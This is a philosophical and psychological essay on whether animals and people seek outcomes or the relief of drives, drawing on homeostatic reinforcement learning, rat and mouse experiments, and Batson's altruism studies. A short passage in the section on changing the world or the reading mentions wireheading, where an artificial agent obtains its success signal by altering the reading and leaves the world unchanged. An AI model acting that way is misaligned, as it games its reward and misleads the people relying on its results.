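Suppose that there is only one quantity, that its set point is 100, and that drive is the square of the distance from it (n = 4 and m = 2, for example). A meal that adds 10 units then has these rewards:

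| Level before the meal | Drive before | Level after | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1,600 | 70 | 900 | 700 |
| 90 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 95 | 25 | 105 | 25 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 110 | 100 | −100 |

In general, a meal of size k is worth k × (2x − k) to an agent whose level is x units too low. The meal is rewarding only if it is less than twice the shortfall, and the best meal is as large as the shortfall. In the earlier larder example, bread was simply assigned a value of 10 before lunch and 1 after it, whereas here the fall in value follows from the state of the body.

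Under the same assumptions, an agent at level 60 prefers a guaranteed meal of 10 units, worth 700, to an even chance of 20 units or nothing, worth 600. One unmet need also reduces the value of meeting another. If the agent is 40 units short of both food and water, with n = 4 and m = 2 as before, the 10-unit meal is worth about 427 instead of 700. Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments in which hunger suppresses sexual behaviour as evidence of this kind of competition between needs.

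### Seeking reward and staying stable

Keramati and Gutkin also proved that seeking reward and keeping the body stable recommend the same behaviour. The agent has to discount the future, so that a reward one step later counts for γ times as much, where γ is less than 1. For any series of steps that ends at the set point,

total discounted reward = starting drive − (1 − γ) × total discounted drive

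The starting drive is the same whatever the agent does, so the agent can increase its total discounted reward only by having less drive along the way. For example, with γ = 0.9, an agent at level 60 could go to 80 and then to 100, earning rewards of 1,200 and 400, for a discounted total of 1,560. If it instead starved itself down to 40 and then ate enough to reach 100 in one step, its rewards would be −2,000 and 3,600, for a discounted total of 1,240. Without discounting, both routes would total 1,600, and the agent would have no reason to avoid starving itself first.

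A detour can still be worthwhile if it prevents something worse. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin simulated, rats received a cue every day before an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the cue came without the ethanol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal. Their bodies had learned to produce heat before they were cold. Such a response is a problem for any theory on which only a present drive can move an animal, because when the cue came there was nothing wrong with the rats' temperature. (Warming up may not be a purposive act, but Keramati and Gutkin predict that an animal would also learn to press a lever for warmth.)

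The proof doesn't show whether the agent is after reward or stability. If the two always go together, behaviour that maximises one will also maximise the other. The dissertation on Tolman and Pepper found the same difficulty in their definition of purpose. Some researchers now prefer to leave reward out of the description. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, suggest that we could think of animals as foraging for "control forces" that regulate their internal state. In simulations they review, agents learned to move their whole bodies as a by-product of this regulation. Walking would then be a subordinate goal, although the walker in the park might describe it as the final one.

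### What is left of the bread

In this theory, an object matters only through K, its effect on the state of the body. If bread and cheese have the same effect, an agent has no reason to prefer one to the other. This is an exact version of Pepper's argument from substitution. It explains why different foods belong to the same class without referring to what the agent thinks of them.

The father who has lost his daughter in a crowd is as hard a case for this view as he was for Pepper, because we can't describe the regulated state without mentioning her. Keramati and Gutkin accepted that their theory covered only rewards with a corresponding regulatory system, and said social rewards remained a challenge.

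Yoshida and colleagues are more hopeful. They cite evidence that circuits in the hypothalamus, the part of the brain that also regulates hunger, track an animal's need for company. They also mention a proposal that people set themselves financial targets, which then work as set points. The evidence about company is more important, because an experimenter can measure what the circuit does independently of what the animal pursues. If any target a person adopts counts as a set point, nothing people wanted could refute the theory, and it is as empty as an object account on which every result is an "object".

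The woman who walks before dinner is a good test, because her level starts at its set point. Suppose the walk lowers it from 100 to 90 and dinner, one step later, restores it. She loses 100 from the walk and gains 0.9 × 100 = 90 from dinner, a net loss of 10. She would do better to stay at home and skip dinner. An agent whose only goal is to stay near its set points will therefore never deliberately make itself hungry.

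This result changes if we add a term that Keramati and Gutkin introduced to explain overeating. The term, T, is a fixed bonus for food that is especially good to eat, whatever the state of the body. If T is 200, dinner without the walk is worth 0.9 × (200 − 100) = 90, while the walk and dinner together are worth 0.9 × (200 + 100) − 100 = 170. It now makes sense for her to go out. But the bonus rewards eating good food rather than being at the set point, so it adds something like an activity to the agent's goals.

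They also show that, when drive is the squared distance, the bonus has the same effect on behaviour as raising the set point by T/(2K). With meals of 10 units, the woman would eat as if her set point were 110. With meals of 20 units and the same bonus, she would eat as if it were 105. A set point that depends on the size of the meal isn't a plausible feature of her body, so it is more natural to say that she likes eating than that she is only regulating a different level.

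### Changing the world or changing the reading

A control loop responds to the perceived value of a variable, which can be brought to the reference level by changing the variable itself or by changing only the reading. In a cold room, someone can light a fire or hold a cup of hot tea against the thermostat. Both remove the error, but the tea leaves the room cold. Writers on AI call it wireheading when an artificial agent obtains its signal of success in the second way.

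The same gap appears in homeostatic reinforcement learning. Because digestion takes time, Keramati and Gutkin assume that an animal calculates reward by estimating the food's effect from its taste and smell, while its body changes by the actual amount. Suppose an agent at level 60 finds a sweet drink that tastes like 10 units of food but contains none. The first sip brings a reward of 700 and leaves the level at 60, so the next sip brings the same reward. Unless the agent learns to correct its estimate, it can keep collecting rewards while it starves. The proof that maximizing reward also keeps the body stable holds only if the estimates are right on average.

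Powers argued that behaviour is mostly the control of perception, so a control loop has only its reading of a level to work with. That is true of the mechanism, but it doesn't follow that the agent's final goal is the reading rather than the level. A merchant weighing coins also has only his balance to go by, but he doesn't press on the pan, because he wants to know what the coins weigh.

People often treat their own perceptions in the same way. The woman who sent money for her brother's operation might refuse the false letters and the induced forgetting. Her refusal is easier to understand if the reference level she cares about is for her brother's health, and she uses her perceptions to check on it. Powers could say instead that the offer disturbs a higher perception, perhaps of herself as someone who knows the truth, but the forgetting would remove that disturbance too.

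## What experiments on animals show about drives and their objects

From about 1950, psychologists found ways to separate food, eating and the end of hunger, which usually occur together. Most of them were testing Hull's theory that a reduction in need makes an animal repeat a response.

| Experiment | Does the animal eat or mate? | Does the need fall? |
|---|---|---|
| A hungry rat drinks saccharin | It drinks | No |
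| An experimenter stops a male rat's copulation before ejaculation | In part | No |
| Milk goes straight into a hungry rat's stomach | No | Yes |
| A rat receives an electric current in its brain | No | No |

Rats learned to work for all four. But experiments on reward are only indirect evidence about goals, because relief could make a rat repeat an act without being the rat's goal. Later experiments, which changed the value of the food, give more direct evidence of that goal.

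### Eating and mating without relief

Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby (1950) gave hungry rats a solution of saccharin, which tastes sweet but contains no nourishment. The rats preferred it to water and learned to run through a maze for it. Pepper had observed that someone who eats a thing and stays hungry treats it as a mistake and tries something else, but these rats kept coming back for the saccharin even though it left them hungry. Sheffield and Roby thought of their studies as "essentially sham-feeding experiments" (quoted in Valenstein and Weber, *Potentiation of Insulin Coma by Saccharin*).

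Rats that had saccharin on 165 successive days liked it as much at the end as at the beginning. If they liked it only because they had learned to treat sweetness as a sign of food, as a defender of Hull could say, it should have lost its attraction when it stopped leading to food. Newborn rats even prefer saccharin to a solution of lactose, the sugar in their mothers' milk, so they can hardly have learned to like it from milk.

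Rats enjoy sweetness, but they also seem to use it to predict nourishment. Swithers and Davidson gave some rats sweet food that contained extra calories and others sweet food that did not. The second group, for whom sweetness was a poor guide to calories, went on to eat more and gain more weight. Natural selection may have made sweetness attractive because it usually accompanied calories, but that wouldn't make calories the rat's goal.

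Valenstein and Weber worried instead that saccharin, though excreted chemically unchanged, might affect the body as it passes through. They injected rats with a dose of insulin that kills about half of untreated animals and let them drink saccharin, water or glucose. In their second test, all the rats that drank saccharin died, compared with two thirds of those that drank water. The difference held across nine tests with 154 rats in the two groups. The explanations they considered would lower a rat's blood sugar further, which is unlikely to relieve hunger. Still, researchers cannot assume that saccharin acts only through its taste.

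Taste without nutrition is a weaker reward than sugar. Beeler, McCutcheon and colleagues (2012), in *Taste uncoupled from nutrition fails to sustain the reinforcing properties of food*, found that taste alone was enough to make animals prefer a solution and drink more of it, but their responding for it didn't increase over time as it did for sucrose. Reward therefore doesn't require a fall in hunger, though nourishment adds to it.

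Sheffield, John Wulff and Robert Backer (1951) then tested sex as a reward. Male rats ran down an alley to a receptive female, and the experimenters separated the pair before the male could ejaculate. The males ran faster as the trials went on, although each trial presumably left them more aroused than before.

Later researchers tested whether male rats come to prefer a place where they have copulated. According to *Modeling Human Sexual Motivation in Rodents*, several intromissions without ejaculation are enough to create this preference, but mounting without intromission is not. Ejaculation seems to be more effective than either. *Do rats have orgasms?* adds that intromissions alone can maintain the preference in males that have never ejaculated, so these males can't be returning because they remember ejaculating.

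One result does favour quiescence. Experimenters put a scent on receptive females to see when males would learn to prefer ejaculating with a scented female. Males did not develop the preference after five intromissions per session, or after one ejaculation if the session ended immediately afterwards. They did develop it if they ejaculated twice, or if they ejaculated once and stayed with the female through the pause that followed, until copulation resumed. The period of rest after ejaculation may therefore matter to the male. But these males also spent longer with the scented female, and the test measured which partner they preferred rather than how hard they would work for one.

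### Relief without eating

Neal Miller and Marion Kessen (1952) tested the opposite case. They fitted hungry rats with stomach tubes and put them in a T-shaped maze. Rats that received milk through the tube on one side and salt water on the other learned to choose the side with the milk, even though they had tasted nothing. Rats that could drink their milk learned faster.

Milk that a rat drinks relieves more hunger than milk put directly into its stomach. In an experiment from the same period, M. Kohn gave rats 14 cubic centimetres of milk by one route or the other and then measured how fast they would work for food. Milk in the stomach promptly reduced the rate, and milk by mouth reduced it further. A second experiment, which measured how much milk the rats drank in the next ten minutes, gave the same pattern. Hull could therefore explain why drinking is the better reward by the extra hunger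 it relieves, without giving drinking any value of its own.

Food in the stomach is a rather poor reward by itself. Sclafani (2016), in *Ingestive Classics*, describes experiments that Garvin Holman published in 1968. When rats could press a bar for food that went straight to the stomach, their pressing faded over nine sessions. Holman had more success when he let hungry rats drink flavoured saccharin for five minutes and then put a nutritious liquid into their stomachs. They came to choose that flavour about 65 per cent of the time, but the preference didn't last.

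It is also unclear whether food in the stomach is rewarding because it relieves hunger. Sugar and fat in the gut can quickly make an animal eat *more* of whatever it was tasting. Sclafani and Ackroff (2019) call this effect "appetition" in *Capsaicin-induced visceral deafferentation does not attenuate flavor conditioning by intragastric fat infusions*. A nutrient that makes a mouse eat faster is doing something other than ending the mouse's hunger. Miller and Kessen showed that an animal need not taste food to find it rewarding, but their rats may have been responding to the arrival of nutrients rather than the reduction of a drive.

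These experiments also show that a need differs from a drive. In *Regulation of Food Intake During Long-Term Loss of Food from the Intestines*, Koopmans surgically joined pairs of rats so that some lost much of the food they ate from the intestine. For five days, these rats did not eat more to make up for the loss. Signals from the mouth, throat, stomach and intestines apparently ended their meals. The rats still needed food, but the drive no longer moved them to eat. Anyone who holds that the final goal is satisfaction therefore has to specify whether they mean satisfaction of the need or of the drive. Pepper meant the drive.

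### A reward with nothing in it

James Olds was working in the psychologist Donald Hebb's laboratory when he gave a rat brief shocks through an electrode in its brain. The rat was in an open field, and Olds noticed that it kept going back to where it had received the last shock, according to a memoir of him (National Academy of Sciences, 2024). He and Peter Milner, a graduate student in the laboratory, then let rats deliver the current to themselves. Their result, published in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954), became one of the best known in psychology.

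*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports that a rat in the test box stepped on the pedal by accident about 25 times in the first hour and at most five times an hour after that. When the pedal delivered a rewarding current, the rat stepped on it at least 200 times in the first hour. At some brain sites, the rate reached 5,000 to 7,000 an hour.

Olds thought this refuted the classical theory of drives, which holds that a drive is a massive input to the nervous system and that reward is the decline of that input. But here a massive input was itself the reward. Such sites were not rare. In an early experiment with 76 electrodes, rats worked to get the current at 36 points and avoided it at 11.

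Olds had evidence that rats sought the current even without a recent shock to make them press or arouse a craving for the next one. Rats also learned to run a maze for the current, and he timed their first run of each day, before they had received any. It took them over 100 seconds on the first day, then about 50, 30 and finally 12.

Well-fed rats also crossed a more painful electrified grid for brain stimulation than rats that had gone without food for 24 hours would cross for food. Perry's objection to such grids still applies, but an experimenter can at least rank two rewards by how much pain rats will endure for each.

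Whether the rats ever had enough depended on where the electrode was. A rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain that helps to control eating and drinking, pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. It seems to have stopped from exhaustion, as Tolman's kitten might have stopped scratching without satisfying anything. A rat with an electrode further forward pressed 1,000 times in a daily one-hour session and still only 1,000 times a day when it had the pedal all day, which looks more like satisfaction.

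The Society for Neuroscience's *Neal Elgar Miller* reports that Miller's rats would work for stimulation that made them behave as if they were hungry. Olds found the same pattern. At one site, stimulation increased eating by almost 50 per cent, and the rat stimulated itself there more than 1,000 times an hour. These findings are evidence against the idea that the current imitates the signal that normally follows relief, so that a rat presses the pedal for the same reason that it eats. If the current had felt like the end of hunger, the rat should have eaten less. Olds allowed that the current might have reached separate but neighboring cells for drive and reward, or that it might have removed some other drive that was keeping the rat from eating.

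Hunger could also make the current more attractive. At one site and one strength of current, a rat pressed three times as often when hungry as when full. In 16 rats, the sites where hunger raised the rate tended to be those where male hormone lowered it, and vice versa. A drive can evidently raise the value of something that does nothing to satisfy it. But rats never meet such a current in nature, so these experiments are much better evidence of what a rat can pursue than of what it does pursue when it looks for food.

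### What the rat expects

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson (1981) found a better way to test goals. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them another kind for free. They then used lithium chloride injections to make some rats ill after eating the earned pellets and others ill after eating the free ones. When the rats had the lever again, those that had learned to dislike the earned pellets pressed it less than the others.

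No pellets arrived during this test, so the rats couldn't discover that pressing now led to something nasty. They must have put together two things they already knew: that the lever produced these pellets, and that these pellets were bad. This is what the formula for derived value predicts for a means whose goal has lost its value. If past rewards had simply stamped in the pressing, the two groups would have pressed equally. (That does happen after long training. Adams reported in 1982 that rats that had earned 500 pellets, instead of 100, went on pressing regardless, as Allport's creatures of habit did.)

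The result supports Perry on one point, that a rat can act on an expectation of a particular food even when another food would satisfy the same hunger. But it doesn't show that the pellets were the rats' final goal. Pepper can say that the pellets were a means to ending hunger and that the rats gave them up because of another drive, the aversion to nausea.

Bernard Balleine (1992) changed how hungry rats were while keeping the food the same. He trained rats to press a lever for food when they weren't hungry, and later tested them hungry, without giving them any food during the test. They pressed no more than rats that were still full, unless they had previously eaten that food while hungry. Likewise, rats that had learned to press while hungry kept pressing when they were full, unless they had already eaten the food while full. The animal has to find out what the food is worth to it in the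 new state before its actions change, a process psychologists call incentive learning.

Pepper can explain the hungry rats. They have a drive but haven't learned that this food will satisfy it, much as the man who wanted salted nuts hadn't learned that he needed water. The full rats are harder to explain this way, because they had no hunger to end but worked as if they did. Hull's formula also predicts that they would press less. Balleine and Dickinson thought that how hard a rat works for a food depends on how good the food was when the rat last ate it. On this view, hunger affects the rat's actions indirectly, by making food better to eat.

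### The lever that tasted of the sea

Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge (2013) found a case in which no such learning was needed. They showed rats a metal lever just before squirting a solution about three times as salty as seawater into their mouths. The rats began to shrink away from the lever. The experimenters then used drugs to deprive the rats of sodium, a condition they had never experienced. The next time the lever appeared, the rats went up to it, sniffed it and nibbled it, as they did with another lever that had signalled sugar. They hadn't tasted salt in their new state, so they could not have learned that it would now be pleasant or helpful.

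Unlike the rats in the salt experiment, Balleine's rats had to taste the food in the new state. The way the experiments used levers can explain this only in part. Balleine's rats pressed a lever to get food, while the lever in the salt experiment was only a signal, and nibbling it achieved nothing. But rats also work more for salt when they are short of it, even the first time, according to *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*. Salt may be a special case, because a sodium shortage has one remedy with one distinctive taste, whereas hundreds of foods with different tastes can end hunger. Evolution could therefore have linked a sodium shortage directly to the taste of sodium. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* shows that a version of the homeostatic model can reproduce this behaviour by combining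 that taste with the size of the shortage.

Either way, the result is a serious problem for the view that animals seek things only because they remember the satisfaction those things gave them, since all these rats could remember about the salt was disgust.

### Wanting and liking

Berridge explains the salt result by distinguishing "wanting" from "liking", using the quotation marks to separate both from conscious desire and pleasure. "Liking" is the immediate pleasantness of a reward. He measures it by the animal's facial expressions. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. "Wanting", or incentive salience, is how strongly a reward, or a signal for it, attracts the animal. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces the idea of incentive salience to Dalbir Bindra, who proposed that signals for a reward take on some of its attraction, and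 Frederick Toates, who added that the strength of this attraction depends on the state of the body.

Wanting and liking usually go together. When we are hungry, we want food more and enjoy it more, and the same is true of warmth when we are cold. According to *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, a shortage of sodium greatly increases both wanting and liking for salt. But experimenters can change one without the other. Rats that have lost almost all the dopamine in the forebrain will starve unless someone feeds them, yet they still lick their lips, a sign of liking, when sugar touches the tongue. Mice with unusually high levels of dopamine run to sugar faster than other mice but don't appear to like it more. In 1991 Berridge and Elliot Valenstein stimulated the part of the hypothalamus that makes rats eat. The rats ate, but they licked their lips no more than usual at the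 taste of the food and, if anything, showed more signs of disgust.

Given this last result, Olds and Milner may have found a way to make rats want something intensely without enjoying it much. *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* (Norgren, 2015) instead credits them with having "brought pleasure into the brain".

The role of dopamine is less settled than the distinction between wanting and liking. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a region usually thought important for wanting, did not change rats' appetite for salt. Wanting salt may depend on other pathways. That would count against one account of how wanting works, but animals could still want things they don't like.

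If wanting and liking can occur separately, that is a problem for Pepper's view that pleasure is the goal of appetition. An animal that pursues something without liking it more is not obviously pursuing pleasure. Pepper could answer that the animal mistakenly expects pleasure, but the rats at the salt lever had no reason to expect any.

This supports Perry less than he might hope, because "wanting" may not involve an expectation. A rat that nibbles a metal lever doesn't act as if it has a view about where the salt will come from. Adams and Dickinson's rats are better examples of what Perry had in mind, because they acted on what they knew about a result.

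Brain recordings also suggest that hunger changes the value of food but not how the brain represents its identity. Rolls (2016), in *Reward Systems in the Brain and Nutrition*, reports that the taste cortex responds to what is in the mouth in the same way whether or not the animal is hungry, while responses in other regions depend heavily on hunger. *Bidirectional valence coding in amygdala intercalated clusters* describes cells in the amygdala, 42.3 per cent of which responded to rewards when mice were hungry. Some of them responded to only one of two rewards that the mice liked about equally. After the mice had eaten freely for a day, they took the rewards a little over half as often, and the cells responded much less. If the cells responded to food only as a way to end hunger, there would be no reason for their responses to differ between two equally attractive foods.

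In flies, a pair of neurons seems to supply the value of sweetness by itself. *From perception to valence* (2025) reports that switching on these neurons made flies accept bitter food they would otherwise refuse. Silencing them removed the extra eating that sweetness causes, but the flies could still recognise sweetness. How much the flies ate still depended on whether they had gone without food or water.

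### Neurons that fall silent at the sight of food

If the final goal is to quiet a drive, we might be able to observe the cells that produce hunger going quiet. The best candidates are the AgRP neurons, a small group in the hypothalamus that become more active as an animal goes without food. Mice eat voraciously when experimenters activate these neurons and may starve when they silence them.

Nicholas Betley and colleagues (2015) found that the activity of these neurons is unpleasant. Mice avoided places and flavours paired with switching the neurons on, and came to prefer those paired with silencing them. Activating neurons that cause thirst also produced avoidance. This is what we would expect from Pepper's theory if hunger has an aversive side.

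In the same year, Yiming Chen and colleagues recorded the neurons in hungry mice as food appeared. The activity dropped within seconds of a mouse detecting the food, often before its first bite, and dropped further for tastier food. The researchers had expected a gradual decline as the mice ate. *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* adds that after this drop the neurons stay quiet throughout the meal.

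If a mouse wanted only to silence these neurons, it could look at its food without eating it, but mice do eat it. The finding seems to show that hunger ends too early to explain why the mouse eats, and that ending hunger isn't the mouse's goal.

This argument assumes that the neurons' activity is the drive, which is doubtful. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* reports that mice still eat a great deal, for tens of minutes, when experimenters stimulate the neurons before food is available and stop before it arrives. Later work found that this lasting effect depends on neuropeptide Y, which the neurons release. So the drive can outlast the firing of the cells that started it, and a mouse whose AgRP neurons have just gone quiet may be as hungry as before.

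The early silence is also provisional. *Ghrelin signalling in AgRP neurons links metabolic state to the sensory regulation* explains that signals from the gut have to confirm that enough food has arrived, or the neurons do not stay quiet. *Sense of Smell as the Central Driver of Pavlovian Appetite Behavior* draws the stronger conclusion that the neurons do not sense the body's nutritional state at all. That goes too far, since fasting gradually activates them and they need feedback from the gut. They seem to combine the present shortage with a forecast of how soon food will correct it. (The forecast can go wrong: *Obesity causes selective and long-lasting desensitization of AgRP neurons to dietary fat* reports that the response to the sight of food weakens in mice that have become obese on a high-fat diet.)

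So the quietening by itself counts against only one form of the satisfaction account, in which the goal is to silence these particular cells. The experiments with earlier stimulation are more damaging. They suggest that the neurons get mice to eat mainly by making food more rewarding, rather than by making hunger unpleasant. Mice came to prefer a food they had eaten after such stimulation, even though the stimulation had ended before the meal and eating could not have relieved it.

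Thirst fits the satisfaction account better. Christopher Zimmerman and colleagues (2016) recorded thirst neurons in mice and found that they combine signals from the mouth with signals about the composition of the blood. Drinking reduced the neurons' activity long before the water could have changed the blood, and eating increased it. *Neurochemical Aspects of the Role of Thirst in Body Fluid Homeostasis*, a 2025 review, confirms that water quenches thirst within minutes, before the gut absorbs it. Yang, Wang and Oka (2021), in *Predicting changes in osmolality*, describe the same kind of anticipation in the release of vasopressin, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain water. *Thirst and Drinking Paradigms* reports that the activity of some neurons is proportional to how unpleasant thirst is. When experimenters stimulated thirst neurons but stopped before offering water, they found no lasting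 effect like the one from hunger neurons. A thirsty mouse seems to drink to end something unpleasant that is happening now.

Another experiment on mice comes closest to the doctor's pill. *Appetite controlled by a cholecystokinin nucleus of the solitary tract* describes using light to switch on a pathway that normally helps to reduce appetite. Hungry mice with no food available spent more time in the chamber where the light came on, and learned to choose the arm of a maze that led to it. Mice that had eaten showed no preference, so the stimulation wasn't pleasant in itself. This is good evidence that a hungry mouse can seek relief from hunger for its own sake.

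However, the mice were choosing between relief and nothing. The woman with the dinner invitation might also take the pill if the restaurant had closed. To test whether relief is all a mouse wants *from food*, an experimenter would have to let it experience both the light and a meal, matched for how much hunger they removed, and then offer it a choice between them. If hungry mice took whichever was quicker, that would support Pepper's view. If they reliably chose the meal, relief would be only part of what they wanted.

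### The satisfaction account that survives

Tolman's claim that a hungry rat ultimately demands physiological quiescence does not generalize well. Rats seek saccharin that leaves them hungry and copulation that leaves them aroused, and they will work for an electrical current that makes them eat. Animals also eat without being hungry. *Control of non-homeostatic feeding in sated mice using associative learning* describes mice that learned to eat in a particular place while hungry and later ate more there when full. To test whether the place merely reminded them of hunger, the experimenters put other mice there hungry, without food. From the comparison, they concluded that the reward of food was the main cause of the extra eating.

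Pepper's own view is harder to refute, because he held that the goal of appetition is pleasure. The results with saccharin and interrupted copulation fit this view well. The salt lever result does not, since the lever attracted rats that could remember only disgust. He could still say that pleasure in the consummatory act is one of the things animals seek, but not that every appetition aims at it.

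A more modest satisfaction account does fit the evidence. On this account, relief is the terminal goal of some acts, such as drinking to end thirst or looking for a way out of hunger when there is no food. In other acts, the animal pursues objects and activities that the drive has made worthwhile. The psychologist Paul Thomas Young defended a similar view. According to *Ingestive Classics*, a series of commentaries from the Society for the Study of Ingestive Behavior, he held that animals learn to seek foods they like rather than foods they need, and that needs may affect their choices by changing what they like. A hungry rat would then want food because it was hungry, but not *in order* to stop being hungry.

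## What experiments on people show about wanting an outcome or its feeling

Studying people allows a further test because, unlike hungry rats, people can want things they will never experience, such as the recovery of the stranger in Parfit's example. If someone would make the same sacrifice for a stranger's recovery whether or not she expected to hear about it, she is probably not doing it to feel good at the news.

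Psychologists came to this test by asking whether anyone is ever unselfish. In the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), the psychologist Daniel Batson says he thinks people who feel empathic concern, an emotion such as sympathy for a person in need, can have someone else's welfare as an "ultimate goal", his term for a terminal goal.

A selfish goal need not be a feeling. A man who wants to be famous after his death has a selfish goal, but it is an outcome he won't live to enjoy. Batson's experiments are still useful because most of the selfish motives he tested were feelings, such as distress, sadness, guilt and pleasure at good news. Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, also distinguish a person's ultimate goal from the by-products of reaching it. A helper may be pleased that she succeeded even if she didn't help for the pleasure,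 much as Butler argued about food.

### Elaine and the shocks

In *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?* (1981), Batson and colleagues had 44 women students watch what seemed to be closed-circuit television of another student, Elaine, visibly in great pain from electric shocks during a memory task. Elaine was an actress on videotape, and nobody received any shocks. After two of the ten trials, the experimenter asked each student whether she would take Elaine's place.

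Half the women knew that they could leave at once if they refused, and the other half knew that they would still have to watch the remaining trials. The experimenters also led half of each group to believe that Elaine shared their values and interests, which should increase their empathy, and the rest to believe that she was quite unlike them.

A woman who wants to end her own distress can either take the shocks or leave, and leaving is much less painful. If she wants Elaine's suffering to stop, leaving achieves nothing. The share of women who agreed to take Elaine's place was:

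| | Free to leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed unlike the watcher | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seemed like the watcher | 91% | 82% |

The women who thought Elaine was like them helped her even when they could leave, while those who thought she was unlike them mostly behaved as if they wanted to stop seeing her suffer.

Each condition had only 11 women, so 91 and 82 per cent mean ten women and nine. Samples this small could easily hide a moderate effect of being free to leave. The difference between two women out of 11 and ten out of 11 in the first column is much harder to attribute to chance.

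Similarity might have affected the women in ways other than through empathy, so a second experiment tried to change how women interpreted their own feelings. The experimenters gave 48 women a placebo. They told some that it would produce warmth and sensitivity, so that they would attribute their sympathy to the pill and notice mainly their distress at Elaine's situation. They told the others that it would make them uneasy, so that they would attribute their distress to the pill and notice mainly their sympathy. Among women who were free to leave, 33 per cent of the distress group and 83 per cent of the sympathy group agreed to help. Among those who had to keep watching, 75 per cent of the distress group and 58 per cent of the sympathy group agreed. Batson's hypothesis didn't predict such a low figure for this last group, but with 12 women in each condition it may be due to chance.

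In-Mind's *Altruism* reports that more than half a dozen experiments with this design consistently fit the pattern. In one of them, Miho Toi and Batson (1982) asked students to help Carol, who had broken her legs in a car accident and missed a month of classes. They told some students to imagine how Carol felt and others to listen objectively. When Carol was going to study at home, where the students wouldn't see her, 71 per cent of those told to imagine her feelings offered to help, compared with 33 per cent of those told to listen objectively. When she was about to return to their class, the figures were 81 and 76 per cent.

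In *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?* (2020), William McAuliffe and colleagues combined the results of many experiments that used these instructions. They concluded that telling people to be objective reduces their concern, while telling them to imagine the other person's feelings hardly raises it above its usual level. So Toi and Batson may have made one group unusually detached rather than making the other unusually caring, and only the detached group tended to leave Carol to manage by herself.

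### Feelings that outlast the encounter

A person who leaves the laboratory no longer sees Elaine but may still feel bad. Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1987) proposed that empathy makes people sad and that they help in order to cheer themselves up. This sadness can easily outlast the encounter, so being free to leave would make little difference to them.

Cialdini's group gave some participants an unexpected payment or praise before asking them to help. Among these participants, those who felt empathy helped no more than anyone else. In a second experiment, participants took a placebo that they believed would keep their mood from changing for a while. Empathic participants then helped less, as we would expect if people help to improve their mood.

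The placebo is a clever test because it changes only what the person believes she can do about her feelings, not the feelings themselves. But news about a drug might also distract her from the victim, as payment or praise might. David Schroeder and colleagues (1988) used a similar placebo and got results that weakly favoured Batson. Experiments that promised to cheer participants up also had conflicting results. Mark Schaller and Cialdini (1988) found that empathic people helped less when they expected to hear a comedy tape, whereas Batson and colleagues (1989) found no such reduction when they promised a mood-improving film.

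Dovidio, Allen and Schroeder (1990) avoided that difficulty by offering different ways to help. Participants thought about one of a student's problems and then had a chance to help her with that problem or with another one. Helping with either should have cheered them up, but empathy increased helping only with the problem they had thought about. I find this the most convincing evidence against Cialdini's explanation, since someone who wanted only to feel better would have had no reason to help more with that problem than with the other.

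Guilt also outlasts the encounter. To test whether people help to avoid it, Batson and colleagues (1988) gave some participants an excuse for refusing, by letting them know that most people before them had refused. The excuse reduced helping among those who felt little empathy but not among those who felt a lot.

People might also expect to keep thinking about the victim, and feeling concern, after they leave. *Premature Release of the Prime*, a chapter on Batson's research, concedes that the results of his experiments would then fit altruism and a desire to end that concern equally well. Stocks, Lishner and Decker (2009), in *Altruism or psychological escape*, therefore told some participants that they would soon forget the person in need. In both experiments, people who felt empathy still helped more than others when they expected to forget. The first experiment also suggested that wanting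 to get someone's suffering out of one's mind may be a separate motive for helping.

Participants who helped turned down something much like the doctor's offer to make a woman forget about her brother's operation, although helping required a much smaller sacrifice than an operation would.

Other experiments tested whether people help because they look forward to good news. Kelly Smith, Jack Keating and Ezra Stotland (1989) found that empathic people helped less when they would not hear how the victim got on. Batson and colleagues (1991) ran a similar comparison and found no such reduction among people with strong empathy. If Batson's group is right, these people wanted an outcome they didn't expect to learn about. But the two results conflict, so they are a poor basis for a general conclusion.

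Cialdini, Brown and colleagues (1997) later suggested another explanation in *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship When One Into One Equals Oneness*. They proposed that people see parts of themselves in those they are close to, so helping a friend is not selfless. This is an objection to altruism, but it doesn't make the final goal a feeling. A man who sees his friend as part of himself can still have her finding somewhere to live as his final goal.

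In their review *Altruism* (2010), Stephen Stich, John Doris and Erica Roedder concluded that Batson's work had not settled whether people are ever altruistic, though it had made more progress than centuries of philosophical argument. That seems fair. The desire for relief from an unpleasant sight explains much of the helping by people who feel little empathy, but it is a poor explanation of helping by people who feel more. The evidence against explanations based on subtler feelings is more limited, and much of it comes from small groups of American students.

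### Nozick's machine

The experiments on helping offer people relief from a bad feeling, whereas Robert Nozick imagined offering them good feelings in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his thought experiment, you would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your head while neuropsychologists stimulated your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend. You could choose your experiences in advance, and once inside you would think they were real. Nozick asked whether you should plug in for life.

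Nozick thought most people would refuse, and that this would show that something matters to us besides how our lives feel from the inside. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, philosophers have mostly used the argument against theories of well-being, especially the theory that only pleasure is good for a person. That use requires an inference from what people prefer to what is good for them. But people's preferences are evidence of what they ultimately want even without that inference.

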